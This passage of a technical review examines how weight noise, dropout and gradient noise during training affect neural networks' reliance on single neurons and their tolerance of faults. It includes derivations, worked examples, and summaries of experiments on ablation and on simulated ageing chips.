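The linear neurons from the earlier comparison of networks A and B show how much of the penalty can remain. Each neuron has an input of 1, an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, so it contributes ab to the output. These contributions must sum to 1.

Under multiplicative noise, a neuron contributes ab(1 + α)(1 + β), where α and β are independent with variance s². For small noise this is about ab(1 + α + β), which has a variance of 2s²·(ab)². The average loss therefore rises by

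s²·Σ(ab)²

In this example, (ab)² is also the squared change in the output when that neuron fails completely, so the penalty directly measures reliance on single neurons.

Under additive noise, as in the earlier comparison, the average loss rises by

(s²/2)·Σ(a² + b²)

For a given contribution ab, the smallest possible value of a² + b² is 2|ab|, reached when a and b have the same size. If the contributions are all positive and sum to 1, these minimum values always add up to 2, however the contributions are distributed among the neurons.

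| Contributions, with a = b in each neuron | Σ(ab)², multiplicative | Σ(a² + b²), additive |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron supplies 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two neurons supply 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.82 | 2 |
| Two neurons supply 0.5 each | 0.50 | 2 |
| A hundred neurons supply 0.01 each | 0.01 | 2 |

These are the average losses, but what training minimises also depends on its update rule. With additive noise, injection minimises the average loss. With multiplicative noise, if the update omits the factor 1 + Δ, its average includes an extra gradient of s²·a·b² for the incoming weight, which is half the 2s²·a·b² that the average loss would give. This rule still favours many neurons, unlike in the RBF network, but less strongly than minimising the average loss would.

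When the neurons differ, additive noise can favour concentrating the work in one of them. Suppose one neuron has an input of 1 and another an input of 0.9. If each neuron's two weights are balanced, a contribution of c adds a penalty of s²·c in the first and 0.9·s²·c in the second, because a smaller input passes on less of the noise in the weights. For a total contribution of 1, the penalty is lowest when the second neuron does all the work, at 0.9s² compared with 0.95s² for an even split. Multiplicative noise still favours the even split, which has a penalty of 0.5s² instead of s². A larger training set might need both neurons for different examples, but additive noise gives no reason to share work that one neuron can do alone.

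### Additive noise as an explicit penalty

Orvieto and colleagues derive a more general form of this result for Gaussian noise injected in the same way. They consider a sum of linear units, each with its own inputs and two layers of weights. Rescaling the layers to minimise the penalty gives a group lasso, a regression penalty that adds up the sizes of whole groups of coefficients and tends to remove some groups entirely. With one input per unit it becomes the ordinary lasso, and with all inputs equal to 1 it is s²·Σ|ab|, as in the example.

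They also explain when the error term in Murray and Edwards's expansion can be ignored. The term is zero if the output has no curvature along any single weight, which is true of the products ab. It also becomes negligible for small noise if the network has enough weights to fit the training data perfectly.

The small fourth-order term from the earlier comparison also matters in wide networks. It adds s⁴/2 to the average loss for every neuron, including neurons with zero weights. With s = 0.1 and 200 neurons, these terms total 0.01, as much as the whole lasso penalty. For a fixed number of neurons this total is constant, so it doesn't change which weights are best, but it does make individual training steps more erratic.

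Orvieto and colleagues therefore advise adding noise to one layer at a time. With two layers, they pick one at random at each step and double the noise variance, which preserves the penalty because each layer receives noise only half the time. They compared this method with adding noise to all layers at once on a regression problem with 40 data points. With 50 hidden neurons, both methods came close to minimising the penalised loss, but with 300, only layer-wise noise did.

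ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million weights, reached about 94.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, when trained without injected noise. Layer-wise noise raised accuracy by 0.3 points, while noise in all layers at once lowered it when the noise's standard deviation exceeded 0.1. These tests used undamaged networks. In the a-and-b example, layer-wise noise gives the same penalty as small noise in both layers, so it makes training more stable without pushing the network any further toward spreading its work.

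## Training with failing neurons, and what removing neurons shows

An engineer who expects neurons to fail can make some of them fail during training. Unlike weight noise, this method also works in the radial basis function networks discussed in the previous section. Researchers first used it around 1990 to prepare networks for faulty hardware. Since 2012 they have used a similar method, dropout, mainly to reduce overfitting, and much of the evidence on how training affects reliance on single neurons comes from dropout.

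### From random faults to dropout

Artificial neural networks are modeled on brains, but they don't share the brain's ability to lose a few cells without visible harm. *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks* reports that perceptrons and radial basis function networks differ markedly in fault tolerance. The training algorithm and the network's initial state also matter. In 1990, Séquin and Clay proposed introducing occasional faults at random places in a network during training. According to the same paper, this can improve tolerance dramatically.

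In *Robustness in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Kerlirzin and Vallet (1993) studied the destruction of neurons. They showed that ordinary backpropagation does not lead to the most robust network possible, and proposed a modified algorithm that improves robustness. In *Theoretical investigation of the robustness of multilayer perceptrons*, Kerlirzin and Réfrégier (1995) found that linear networks with one hidden layer can become much more robust without any loss in normal use. This is possible because networks that differ in robustness can produce the same output, like the earlier networks with one neuron and with a hundred. Ordinary training uses only the output error, so it does not distinguish between them.

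Choosing faults at random leaves most of them untried at each step. In *Robust fault tolerant training of feedforward neural networks*, Arad and El-Amawy (1994) instead included the failure of every single hidden neuron in each weight update, and reported that this produced a very robust internal representation. With 20 hidden neurons, each update must account for 20 damaged networks, and the method still covers only one failure at a time.

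Tolerance can also come from the patterns a hidden layer forms. Judd and Munro (1992), in *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, let hidden neurons misfire at random during training and found that both the average and the smallest distance between the patterns for different inputs grew with the misfire probability. Suppose three neurons output 000 for one input and 111 for another. If a single misfire turns 000 into 010, the result is still closer to 000 than to 111, so the next layer can recover the right answer.

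All of this work dates from the 1990s and is not evidence about current networks. The idea returned with dropout, which *Synaptic Failure is a Flat Minima Optimizer* (Singh, 2023) credits to Hinton and colleagues in 2012. At every training step, dropout sets each neuron's output in a layer to 0 with a fixed probability, typically one half. It is turned off after training. Dropout is meant to prevent co-adaptation, in which neurons become useful only in combination with particular others. A dropped neuron behaves exactly like a crashed one during that step, but a common version of dropout also scales up the surviving neurons to keep the average output the same, which broken hardware does not do.

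### The cost of an uneven spread

For a linear output, a short calculation gives the effect of dropout on the loss. Let the output be f = Σc_i, where c_i is the contribution of neuron i, meaning its own output times its outgoing weight. Dropout at rate p multiplies each contribution by a random factor m_i, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. The average of m_i is 1, so the average output stays at f. The average of m_i² is 1/(1 − p), so the variance of m_i is

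1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p)

The neurons drop out independently, so their variances add up. If t is the target, the average squared error is therefore

(f − t)² + p/(1 − p)·Σc_i²

As with multiplicative weight noise, an even spread is therefore the cheapest way to produce a given output.

Dropping neurons and adding weight noise can be compared because p/(1 − p) takes the place of the noise variance s² in the penalty. Dropping half the neurons corresponds to weight noise with a standard deviation of 100 percent of each weight. The strongest noise that Murray and Edwards examined in detail had a variance of 0.0533, which corresponds to dropping about 5 percent of the neurons.

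Minimising the whole expression shows how much the penalty reduces accuracy. With n interchangeable neurons, a target of 1 and a dropout rate of one half, each neuron's best contribution is 1/(n + 1). One neuron then outputs 0.5, two together output 0.667, and a hundred output 0.990. If one of the hundred fails after training, the output drops to 0.980. A network with many interchangeable neurons can therefore train with dropout and lose almost no accuracy in normal use, while a small one loses much more.

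Singh, following Baldi and Sadowski, gives a variance proportional to p(1 − p) and concludes that dropout regularises most strongly at a rate of one half. That formula is for dropout without rescaling of the surviving neurons' outputs, so the average output shrinks to (1 − p)f. Dividing the variance by the square of that average gives p/(1 − p) again. With rescaling, the penalty keeps growing beyond a rate of one half, and at 0.9 it is nine times as large as at one half.

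The penalty depends on how much a neuron contributes on the training examples, so it helps less against other kinds of fault. If a neuron is silent for a given input, dropping it does not change the output, however large its outgoing weight. But if a fault makes the neuron fire permanently, the whole weight reaches the output, and training with silenced neurons does not prepare the network for this. Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, had already pointed out that a failed hidden neuron can cause much worse errors than the loss of its contribution.

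### A bound for rare crashes

El-Mhamdi and colleagues derive a similar formula, starting from hardware in which every neuron is a physical part. In their model, each neuron crashes independently with probability p, and the surviving neurons are not rescaled. Assessing the effect of crashes exactly would require running the network with every possible subset of neurons missing, or 2ⁿ runs for n neurons. They prove that even approximating it within a constant error is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

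They avoid this difficulty by restricting the problem. They assume that p is small, between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and that every layer has at least about 100 neurons. They also assume that neighbouring neurons in a layer compute similar things, so that a wider layer represents the same function in finer detail. They call this the continuous limit. Under these assumptions, crashes in one layer change the output by an error with

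mean ≈ −p·Σc_i and variance ≈ p·Σc_i²

Here c_i is the neuron's output times the derivative of the network's output with respect to it. This product is a first-order estimate of how much the network's output falls when that neuron fails. For small p, this variance is almost the same as the dropout penalty.

The approximation leaves out a remainder, which for the variance is at most a constant times (p + 1/n)³. The constant depends on the derivatives of the function the network computes. With p = 0.0001 and 100 neurons that contribute 0.01 each, the main term is 10⁻⁶ and the cube is slightly larger, so the remainder could be as large as the main term unless the constant is small. With 1,000 neurons that contribute 0.001 each, the main term is 10⁻⁷ and the cube is about 10⁻⁹. A layer of 100 neurons can therefore be too narrow for the estimate to be reliable at the lowest failure rates.

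El-Mhamdi and colleagues turn the variance into a guarantee with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. If 1,000 neurons contribute 0.001 each and fail with probability 0.001, the average loss of output is 0.001 and the variance is 10⁻⁶. The chance of losing 0.011 or more is then at most 10⁻⁶/0.01², or 1 percent. If one neuron supplied the whole output, the same inequality would give a bound of 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Even the 1 percent bound is very loose, since a loss of 0.011 requires at least 11 of the 1,000 neurons to fail, and the actual probability of that is about one in a hundred million.

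Wide layers cannot make up for a narrow one, because the variances from different layers add up. All else being equal, two layers of 100 neurons each have a combined variance proportional to 1/100 + 1/100, or 0.02. If the same 200 neurons are split into layers of 190 and 10, the sum is 1/190 + 1/10, or about 0.105, which is about five times as large.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues turn the variance formula into a regulariser, a set of penalties that training minimises together with the loss. Its central term is

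λ·Σ(y_i·∂L/∂y_i)²

where y_i is a neuron's output, L the loss and λ the strength of the penalty. Further terms discourage large differences in total incoming weight between neurons, abrupt changes between neighbours and large weights. In their test, the regulariser made networks about as resilient as dropout did.

Unlike the dropout penalty, the central term discourages reliance on single neurons only while errors remain, because it uses the derivative of the loss instead of the derivative of the output. For a squared error, the loss derivative contains the factor f − t, which is 0 when the network fits an example exactly. The term then vanishes even if a single neuron supplies the whole output.

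Another experiment used sigmoid networks with about 100 neurons, trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at ten dropout rates between 0 and 0.06. Neurons in the first layer then crashed with probability 0.05. Training at a dropout rate close to the later failure rate made networks more robust. When used to rank the networks by dropout rate, the variance formula got 3.6 percent of pairs wrong, while older bounds based on the overall size of the weight matrices got 25 to 32 percent wrong.

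This supports the formula as a measure of tolerance, at least for small smooth networks. The formula rests on a Taylor expansion, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues say fails for ReLU, a common activation function with a sharp corner at 0. The continuous limit also assumes that neighbouring neurons already do similar work, so each can compensate if another fails. The theorem shows that such a network tolerates crashes, but not that noisy training produces one, which is much of what the noise explanation has to prove.

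For very small failure probabilities, El-Mhamdi and colleagues add redundancy outside the network by running several copies and taking the median of their outputs. In a test on MNIST, their algorithm required 20 copies of a network with 500 neurons in its first layer to keep the probability of an added error greater than 0.009 under 1 in 100,000.

### Removing more and more neurons

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) directly measured how much trained networks relied on single neurons by removing neurons from them. They used a perceptron with two hidden layers for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, producing a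 grid of outputs called a feature map. In these networks, they treated each feature map as one unit.

They removed a unit by fixing its output at 0. Fixing it at its average value instead did more damage. They removed units one after another in ten different random orders and plotted accuracy against the share removed. In the two convolutional networks, they removed feature maps only from the last three layers.

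A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising them, because the images no longer predict the labels. Networks trained with some or all of their labels shuffled lost training accuracy much faster as units were removed than networks trained on true labels did, although the rate of loss did not always follow the share of shuffled labels exactly. Adding random noise to all units at once also hurt the memorising networks more.

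The pattern also held without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images withstood removal better than the five that did worst. The learning rate differed among these networks, so it may have influenced both accuracy and robustness. In a separate set of 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the removal curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that networks which generalise well are not always fault tolerant.

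Dropout had a more limited effect. Morcos and colleagues trained perceptrons with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, on true labels and on shuffled ones. Each network lost little training accuracy until the share of removed units reached its dropout rate. Past that point, accuracy fell much faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels. The networks trained on true labels were about equally robust at all three dropout rates.

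Morcos and colleagues had predicted such a limit. They argued that a network with spare capacity can withstand dropout by storing the same information in several units, but that it needs only enough copies for the dropout rate used in training. If each piece of information has three copies, removing 10 percent of the units at random destroys all three copies of a given piece with a probability of about 0.1 percent. Removing half the units raises that probability to 12.5 percent.

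A removal curve measures how well a network tolerates losing many neurons, not its reliance on single neurons in the strict sense. In the same example, where the network has three copies of everything, losing any one neuron changes no decision, but accuracy still collapses once enough neurons are gone. A network can therefore have a steep removal curve without relying on any single neuron.

Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, separately varied the dropout rate in training and the share of neurons removed in testing. They trained perceptrons with two to five hidden layers on MNIST and averaged over 20 training runs and 100 random removals per network. They classified each combination of rates by how more training data affected the test loss. With a dropout rate of 0.1 in training, more data lowered the loss until they removed about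 60 percent of the neurons in testing. Beyond that, more data raised the loss. When they removed 70 percent, more data helped only if the dropout rate in training was at least about 0.25. At dropout rates above about 0.7, the networks no longer learned effectively.

These results agree with Morcos and colleagues' finding that networks trained on true labels were similarly robust across dropout rates. They do not show that accuracy stays intact up to 60 percent, because a loss can fall with more data and still be high.

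Theory also gives a reason to doubt that dropout works mainly by making copies. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025) finds that in a model with two hidden neurons, ordinary training leads both to pick up similar noise from the training labels. With dropout, they train separately part of the time and develop more independent representations. The best dropout rate was close to zero for clean labels and rose with label noise, so a rate chosen for generalisation may not suit fault tolerance.

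The clearest improvement in the removal tests came from batch normalisation, which adds no deliberate noise. It rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread, using the other examples in the same training batch. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently more robust to the removal of units than those trained without it. Their units also responded less selectively to single classes, while each carried more information about the classes overall.

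### Damage to a single class

Morcos and colleagues found that highly class-selective units were no more important than others, and suggested that studying such units might be misleading. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy does not show what these units do. They tested AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers, on photographs of 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percent and on bedrooms by 15 percent. Removing another unit halved accuracy on waterfalls.

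Averaging explains the difference, because a 23-point fall in accuracy on one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points if nothing else changes. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units caused a drop of over 10 percent in at least one class when removed. Choosing the worst of 365 classes always exaggerates the damage somewhat, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random combinations of units for comparison, which did less damage to individual classes. Removing the ten most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 percent, while removing random units made almost no difference.

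A smaller analysis, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), similarly found that some units matter for most classes, others for particular classes and some for none. Fault tolerance tests that report only average accuracy can therefore miss a fault that leaves a network almost unable to recognize one class.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether dropout reduces this kind of reliance. They trained AlexNet with half of the feature maps in the fifth convolutional layer dropping out at random, and compared it with a baseline without dropout in that layer. Removing any single unit from the fifth layer then did much less damage to the class it harmed most. But this damage rose in the fourth layer, so dropout had moved some of the reliance there, and the network was about 2 percent less accurate overall. Batch normalisation in all five layers reduced the damage in every layer,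 with accuracy similar to the baseline.

### Neuron-by-neuron tests since 2025

*Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct recent comparison of networks trained with and without failing neurons. Gutknecht and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST in which three of the hidden layers had only five neurons each. In some networks, they used a form of dropout that silenced one randomly chosen neuron in a given layer on every forward pass. After training, they removed each neuron in turn and measured test accuracy, over ten training runs. Losing one neuron reduced accuracy on average by 2.8 to 16.9 percent in the ordinary networks and by less than 0.3 percent in the layers trained with dropout. With no neurons removed, the networks had almost the same accuracy.

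They also measured how much information about the correct digit depends on each neuron. Their degree of vulnerability is

v = Σ I(X_j; Y | all other neurons)/I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y) is the information that the whole layer carries about the digit Y, and each term in the sum is what neuron j adds when all the others are known. If three neurons are exact copies, v is 0, because no single loss destroys any information. If the answer depends on whether an odd number of the three neurons are on, v is 3, because every neuron is essential.

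Dropout lowered vulnerability roughly 100-fold. A separate measure of redundancy, the number of neurons that can each supply the same information, rose only moderately, and only in the first of the three layers. Copying information across neurons therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Information can also survive the loss of any one neuron when no neuron carries it alone, for instance when any two of three neurons are enough to recover it, similar to the patterns that Judd and Munro described.

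A damaged network may fail even if its vulnerability is low, because the fixed weights of the next layer may not use the information that the remaining neurons hold. In the ordinary networks, a neuron's share of the vulnerability still predicted the damage from its removal fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The layers are very small, and the test repeats the kind of failure used in training.

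In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, Kurosawa (2026) separated the effect of training from that of built-in redundancy, though for input channels instead of neurons. Kurosawa trained event detectors on eight channels of seismic, fibre-optic and machine vibration data, silencing each channel with probability 0.2 during training. When sensors failed, simple detectors trained this way did as well as a network with eight parallel branches and three output units.

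The branched network did better than the simple ones under heavy background noise, mostly because of how it was trained. Without channel dropout in training, its score fell from 0.899 to 0.603, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Switching off its spare branches and outputs reduced its advantage only modestly.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare ordinary networks, neuron by neuron, with networks trained with weight or gradient noise. Gutknecht and colleagues' result does not fill this gap, because silencing one neuron in five is a strong disturbance. For a linear output, dropping neurons independently at that rate has the same penalty as multiplicative weight noise with a standard deviation of 50 percent. That penalty is about twice that of Murray and Edwards's 40 percent noise.

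## Gradient noise on a simulated ageing chip

Gradient noise became known in modern deep learning as a way to get difficult networks to train at all. Engineers later used it to prepare a network for a chip whose transistors slow down with age. Unlike weight noise, gradient noise stays in the weights, which changes both how large its drawbacks are and how strongly it pushes training towards flat regions of the loss.

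### Noise that helps training start

Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*, add a Gaussian random number to every component of the gradient at every step. The variance of the noise falls as training proceeds:

σ_t² = c/(1 + t)^0.55

Here t counts the steps, and c is 0.01, 0.3 or 1, depending on the task. They found that decreasing noise worked better than constant noise. With c = 0.01, the standard deviation starts at 0.1 and drops to about 0.008 after 10,000 steps. If the gradient did not pull the weights back, the noise over those steps would move each weight by about 0.012 at a learning rate of 0.01. Noise held at the starting level would move it by about 0.1.

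The first test used a perceptron with 20 hidden layers of 50 neurons, trained on MNIST. Over 40 runs from simple random starting weights, gradient noise raised average test accuracy from 43.1 to 52.7 percent, and the best run's accuracy from 89.9 to 96.7 percent. With starting weights designed for very deep networks, noise made almost no difference. Noise also didn't help a network with only 5 layers.

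The noise had its largest effect when all weights started at zero. Every hidden neuron then outputs zero, no gradient reaches the weights, and the network can learn only the biases of its output layer. Without noise, average accuracy stayed at 10.1 percent, about the level of guessing. With noise, it reached 49.7 percent, and the best run reached 94.5 percent. The noise moved the weights away from zero, so gradients could then train them as usual.

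The method also helped more specialised networks. It cut the error of a network called Neural Programmer from 4.7 to 1.3 percent on questions about tables with five columns. Among 7,290 attempts to train a network to multiply binary numbers, it raised the number with an error below 1 percent from 28 to 58. It also lowered the training error of a question-answering network with a separate memory from 10.5 to 9.6 percent, which suggests better optimisation and not just less overfitting. Neelakantan and colleagues did not test damaged networks.

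### A chip simulated gate by gate

Sarmadi and colleagues used similar gradient noise against transistor ageing. They designed a chip that holds an entire network for MNIST, with four layers of 30, 30, 10 and 10 neurons. The design has about 1.3 million logic cells in a 14-nanometre technology. They simulated how long signals take to pass through these cells at 0.8 and 0.6 volts and at 21 levels of ageing, using 500 test images with equal numbers of each digit.

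An ageing level of 30 percent means that a transistor spends 30 percent of the time under electrical stress, not that the chip is 30 percent of the way through its lifetime. A level of 0 percent is a fresh chip, and 100 percent is the worst case. In the main tests, the clock ran at the fresh chip's nominal speed, which left no margin for slower transistors.

The ordinary network's accuracy dropped abruptly as the chip aged. At 0.8 volts, it fell by about 30 percent at 30 percent ageing, and by up to 70 percent at 35 percent ageing. At 0.6 volts, it fell by about 55 percent at only 20 percent ageing. Sarmadi and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up from layer to layer.

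These errors differ from the loss of a neuron. Late signals most often corrupt the high-order bits of a number. The chip stores numbers in 16 bits, 10 for the whole part and 6 for the fraction, so an error in the top bit changes a value by 512, while an error in the lowest bit changes it by 1/64. A high-order error resembles the earlier example of a neuron that sends −1,000, and dividing the work among more neurons gives little protection against it. The theorems about spreading also assume that neurons fail independently, but these neurons age together and share a clock.

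The ReLU activation function can limit the effect of errors. It replaces every negative number with 0, so an error that makes a neuron's sum strongly negative only sets the neuron's output to 0. Sarmadi and colleagues found slightly fewer wrong values in the third layer than in the second, which they attribute to ReLU.

Ageing can also harm much larger networks. *The Effect of Asymmetric Transistor Aging on Systolic Arrays* (2025) reports simulations in which transient failures at a rate below 1 percent lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 by 32 to 50 percent. As a remedy, it proposes changing the hardware and the way engineers design it, not the training.

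### Training for an aged chip

Ideally, training would minimise the loss on the fresh and aged chips together. Sarmadi and colleagues rule this out because it would require computing gradients through the simulated hardware, so they use noise to imitate the faulty computation in three ways.

For activation noise, they measured the errors that ageing caused in the network's values and fitted the mean and standard deviation of those errors. They averaged these fits over the ageing levels and trained a network with matching Gaussian noise. It outperformed the ordinary network at every ageing level and both voltages, with a gain of about 52 percent at 0.8 volts and 45 percent ageing.

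Sarmadi and colleagues also added random numbers with mean zero to the gradients. They trained one network this way and tested it at all ageing levels. At 0.6 volts, its largest gain was 25 percent, at 20 percent ageing. At 0.8 volts, it performed better than the ordinary network above 30 percent ageing but worse below it. They regard this loss as a trade-off for making the network robust. Combining the two kinds of noise did not reduce the effects of ageing at either voltage, and they do not explain why.

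The gains from gradient noise are hard to interpret because Sarmadi and colleagues report neither the scale of the noise nor any repeated training runs. With 500 images, an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain a gain of 25 percent, but a lucky training run might. Neelakantan and colleagues had a best run of 96.7 percent when the average was 52.7. The benefit they saw from gradient noise also disappeared in a 5-layer network, so better optimisation is not an obvious explanation for the gains in a 4-layer one. The plots show normalised accuracy, so a gain of 25 percent is not necessarily 25 more correct images in every hundred.

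Sarmadi and colleagues did not remove individual neurons, so their experiment provides no direct evidence about reliance on single neurons. The network has only 80 neurons, so removing each in turn from both the ordinary network and the one trained with gradient noise would take little computing time and would test the explanation directly.

They did not examine the mechanism directly, but they counted the wrong values in each layer of the network trained with activation noise. Its last layer had relatively fewer errors than the ordinary network's. This could happen even if training did not make the network rely less on single neurons. The fitted noise had a nonzero mean, so later layers could learn to compensate for errors that tend in one direction. If ageing raises a neuron's output by 3 on average, for example, the next layer can adjust its biases to offset part of the shift.

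A simpler remedy is to lengthen the clock period. At 0.8 volts, increasing it from 0.185 to 0.190 nanoseconds kept the ordinary network's accuracy stable almost up to worst-case ageing. Even if training with noise worked perfectly, it would therefore shorten the clock period by less than 3 percent at that voltage. With activation noise and a period of 0.187 nanoseconds, accuracy recovered for ageing of up to almost 50 percent.

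### The cost of noise near a minimum

A calculation with one weight shows how gradient noise differs from weight noise. Suppose that the loss near a minimum is ½hw², where w is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. The gradient is hw. With learning rate η and gradient noise ν of variance σ², each step gives

w_new = (1 − ηh)·w − ην

The first term pulls the weight back towards the minimum, and the second pushes it away at random. After many steps the two balance, and the variance V of the weight no longer changes:

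V = (1 − ηh)²·V + η²σ²

Solving for V gives

V = ησ²/(h(2 − ηh))

The average excess loss is half the curvature times this variance:

½hV = ησ²/(2(2 − ηh))

The increase in loss caused by the noise barely depends on the curvature, because a given displacement raises the loss more at a sharp minimum, but the gradient there also pulls the weight back more strongly. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020) prove the general version for many weights in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*. The noise need not be Gaussian, but its variance must be finite and steady.

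Weight noise of variance s² instead adds s²h/2 to the average loss, by the trace formula from the first section. With η = 0.01 and σ = s = 0.1, the two costs are:

| Curvature | Gradient noise | Weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | 0.0000251 | 0.005 |
| h = 10 | 0.0000263 | 0.05 |

When curvature increases tenfold, the loss added by gradient noise rises by about 5 percent, while the loss added by weight noise rises tenfold. The loss added by gradient noise depends strongly on curvature only when ηh approaches 2, where training becomes unstable. With h = 10, that would require a learning rate near 0.2.

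The small increases in loss shown in the table add up over many weights. If Sarmadi and colleagues' network takes the standard MNIST images of 28 by 28 pixels, it has 24,900 weights and biases. At 0.000025 each, constant gradient noise would raise the loss by about 0.62, which is large given that guessing uniformly among ten digits has a loss of 2.3. The true figure would be lower, because the increase takes too long to reach its full size in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Even so, gradient noise could have lowered accuracy on a lightly aged chip in this way.

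Ordinary training already contains gradient noise, because each batch holds only part of the training data. Liu and colleagues approximate the variance of this sampling noise as proportional to the curvature h. Replacing σ² with a·h, where a is a constant, gives an excess loss of about ηah/4 for small learning rates. Sampling noise therefore raises the loss more at sharper minima, whereas noise of equal size on every weight raises it by nearly the same amount at sharp and flat minima.

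### The push along a valley

A large network usually has many sets of weights that fit the training data equally well, and these can form a continuous valley in the loss. Let u be the position along the valley floor and v the distance from it, and let the loss be ½h(u)·v². The valley is narrow where h is large and wide where h is small. The slope along the floor is

½h′(u)·v²

where h′ is the rate at which the curvature changes. Gradient noise keeps v moving around zero. The average of v² is the variance V, which for small ηh is about ησ²/(2h). The average slope is therefore

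(ησ²/4)·h′(u)/h(u)

This is the derivative of (ησ²/4)·ln h(u), so on average gradient noise pushes the weights towards flatter parts of the valley, as if the loss contained this expression as an extra term.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, prove a general version of this result for very small learning rates. When the noise is equal in all directions, the weights take a random walk along the valley and also receive this push. If there are several directions across the valley, the product of their curvatures replaces h. The coefficient in their corollary is twice the one here, but their main theorem implies the smaller value.

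The push is weak. With the same values as before, moving from h = 10 to h = 1 saves 0.000058 under gradient noise, compared with 0.045 under weight noise. The push is also slow compared with the random walk. If ln h changes by 1 for each unit of u, the push moves the weight by 0.00000025 per step, while the noise moves it by about 0.001 in a random direction. Random steps partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps, but the push still needs about 16 million steps to move the weight as far as the noise does.

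Under weight noise, the corresponding push at h = 1 is 0.00005 per step. The random part along the valley is only slightly larger, so the accumulated push equals the accumulated random movement after about two steps.

### When the random walk leads to sharper places

With many weights, the random walk can outweigh the push even on average. Orvieto and colleagues, in their study of anticorrelated noise, analyse a valley with the loss

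L = ½v²·‖u‖²

where u now has d components and ‖u‖² is the sum of their squares. Every point with v = 0 lies on the valley floor, and the curvature across it is h = ‖u‖². The flattest place is therefore where all components of u are zero.

At each step, the random walk adds η²σ² to the average of ‖u‖² for each of the d components. The push towards flatness subtracts η²σ² only once. The average change in curvature is thus about

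(d − 1)·η²σ²

With d = 100, η = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the curvature rises on average from 1 to about 2 in 10,000 steps. The weights drift to sharper places despite the push toward flatter ones, because many more directions lead outward than inward.

If the noise is instead removed from the weights at the next step, which is equivalent to weight noise, the curvature in the same valley falls from 1 to about 0.14 over the same 10,000 steps with s = 0.1. Orvieto and colleagues prove that noise that stays in the weights eventually leads to sharper regions in a valley with enough dimensions. They also prove that noise removed at the next step leads to flatter regions in any number of dimensions, if it is weak enough.

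They also tested the idea on a network similar to ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10. They trained it without added noise for 75 passes through the data, by which point it had settled, and then turned the noise on. Removing the noise at the next step helped the network recover from its poor minimum much better than leaving the noise in place. In a related experiment that used noise from the start, leaving it in place never matched the test accuracy of removing it, whatever the noise strength. None of these networks ran on faulty hardware, so the comparison covers flatness and accuracy, not fault tolerance.

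### How Adam changes the noise

All of these figures are for plain gradient descent, but Sarmadi and colleagues used Adam, a common training method that gives each weight its own step size. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the root mean square of recent gradients. When noise dominates the gradient, this root mean square is about σ, so the effective learning rate becomes η/σ.

Replacing η with η/σ in the formula for small learning rates changes the excess loss from ησ²/4 to ησ/4, so doubling the noise doubles the excess loss instead of quadrupling it. Adam scales the random steps back to about η, so their size hardly changes, but the useful part of the gradient shrinks and training progresses more slowly. Even if Sarmadi and colleagues had reported their noise scale, it would not be directly comparable to the same scale in plain gradient descent.

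Liu and colleagues give a different formula for Adam, in which the excess loss grows with curvature and does not depend on the noise variance. The same formula follows if the noise shrinks in proportion to the gradient. Sampling noise can behave this way when a network fits all its training examples, but fixed-size noise that the programmer adds to every gradient does not.

### Flat but not spread

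Even if training reaches a flatter region of the loss, the network may still rely on a few weights. In the two-weight network from the earlier sections, the loss is half the squared error and the output T₁ + T₂ is linear in the weights, so the second derivatives of the loss depend only on the inputs. Both inputs are 1, so every entry of the Hessian is 1 and its trace is 2. The trace is the same at (1, 0), where one weight produces the whole output, as at (0.5, 0.5), where the two weights contribute equally.

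The weights that sum to 1 form a straight valley of constant width in the loss, so gradient noise does not push the weights, on average, towards the even split or any other. It only makes the gap between T₁ and T₂ follow a random walk, whose variance grows by 2η²σ² per step.

Removing one of the two weights at random changes the output by an average squared amount of

(1 + (T₁ − T₂)²)/4

as long as the weights sum to 1. For the even split, this is 0.25. After a million steps with η = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the average rises to about 0.75. Starting from (1, 0), it rises from 0.5 to about 1. In this model, gradient noise makes the loss of a weight more damaging on average, whatever the starting split. Weight decay would limit the wandering, but then the weight decay would be sharing out the work, not the noise.

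The linear networks A and B from the first section also have Hessians with the same trace, because the only nonzero curvature in each is 2. The average push from gradient noise therefore does not distinguish between them either.

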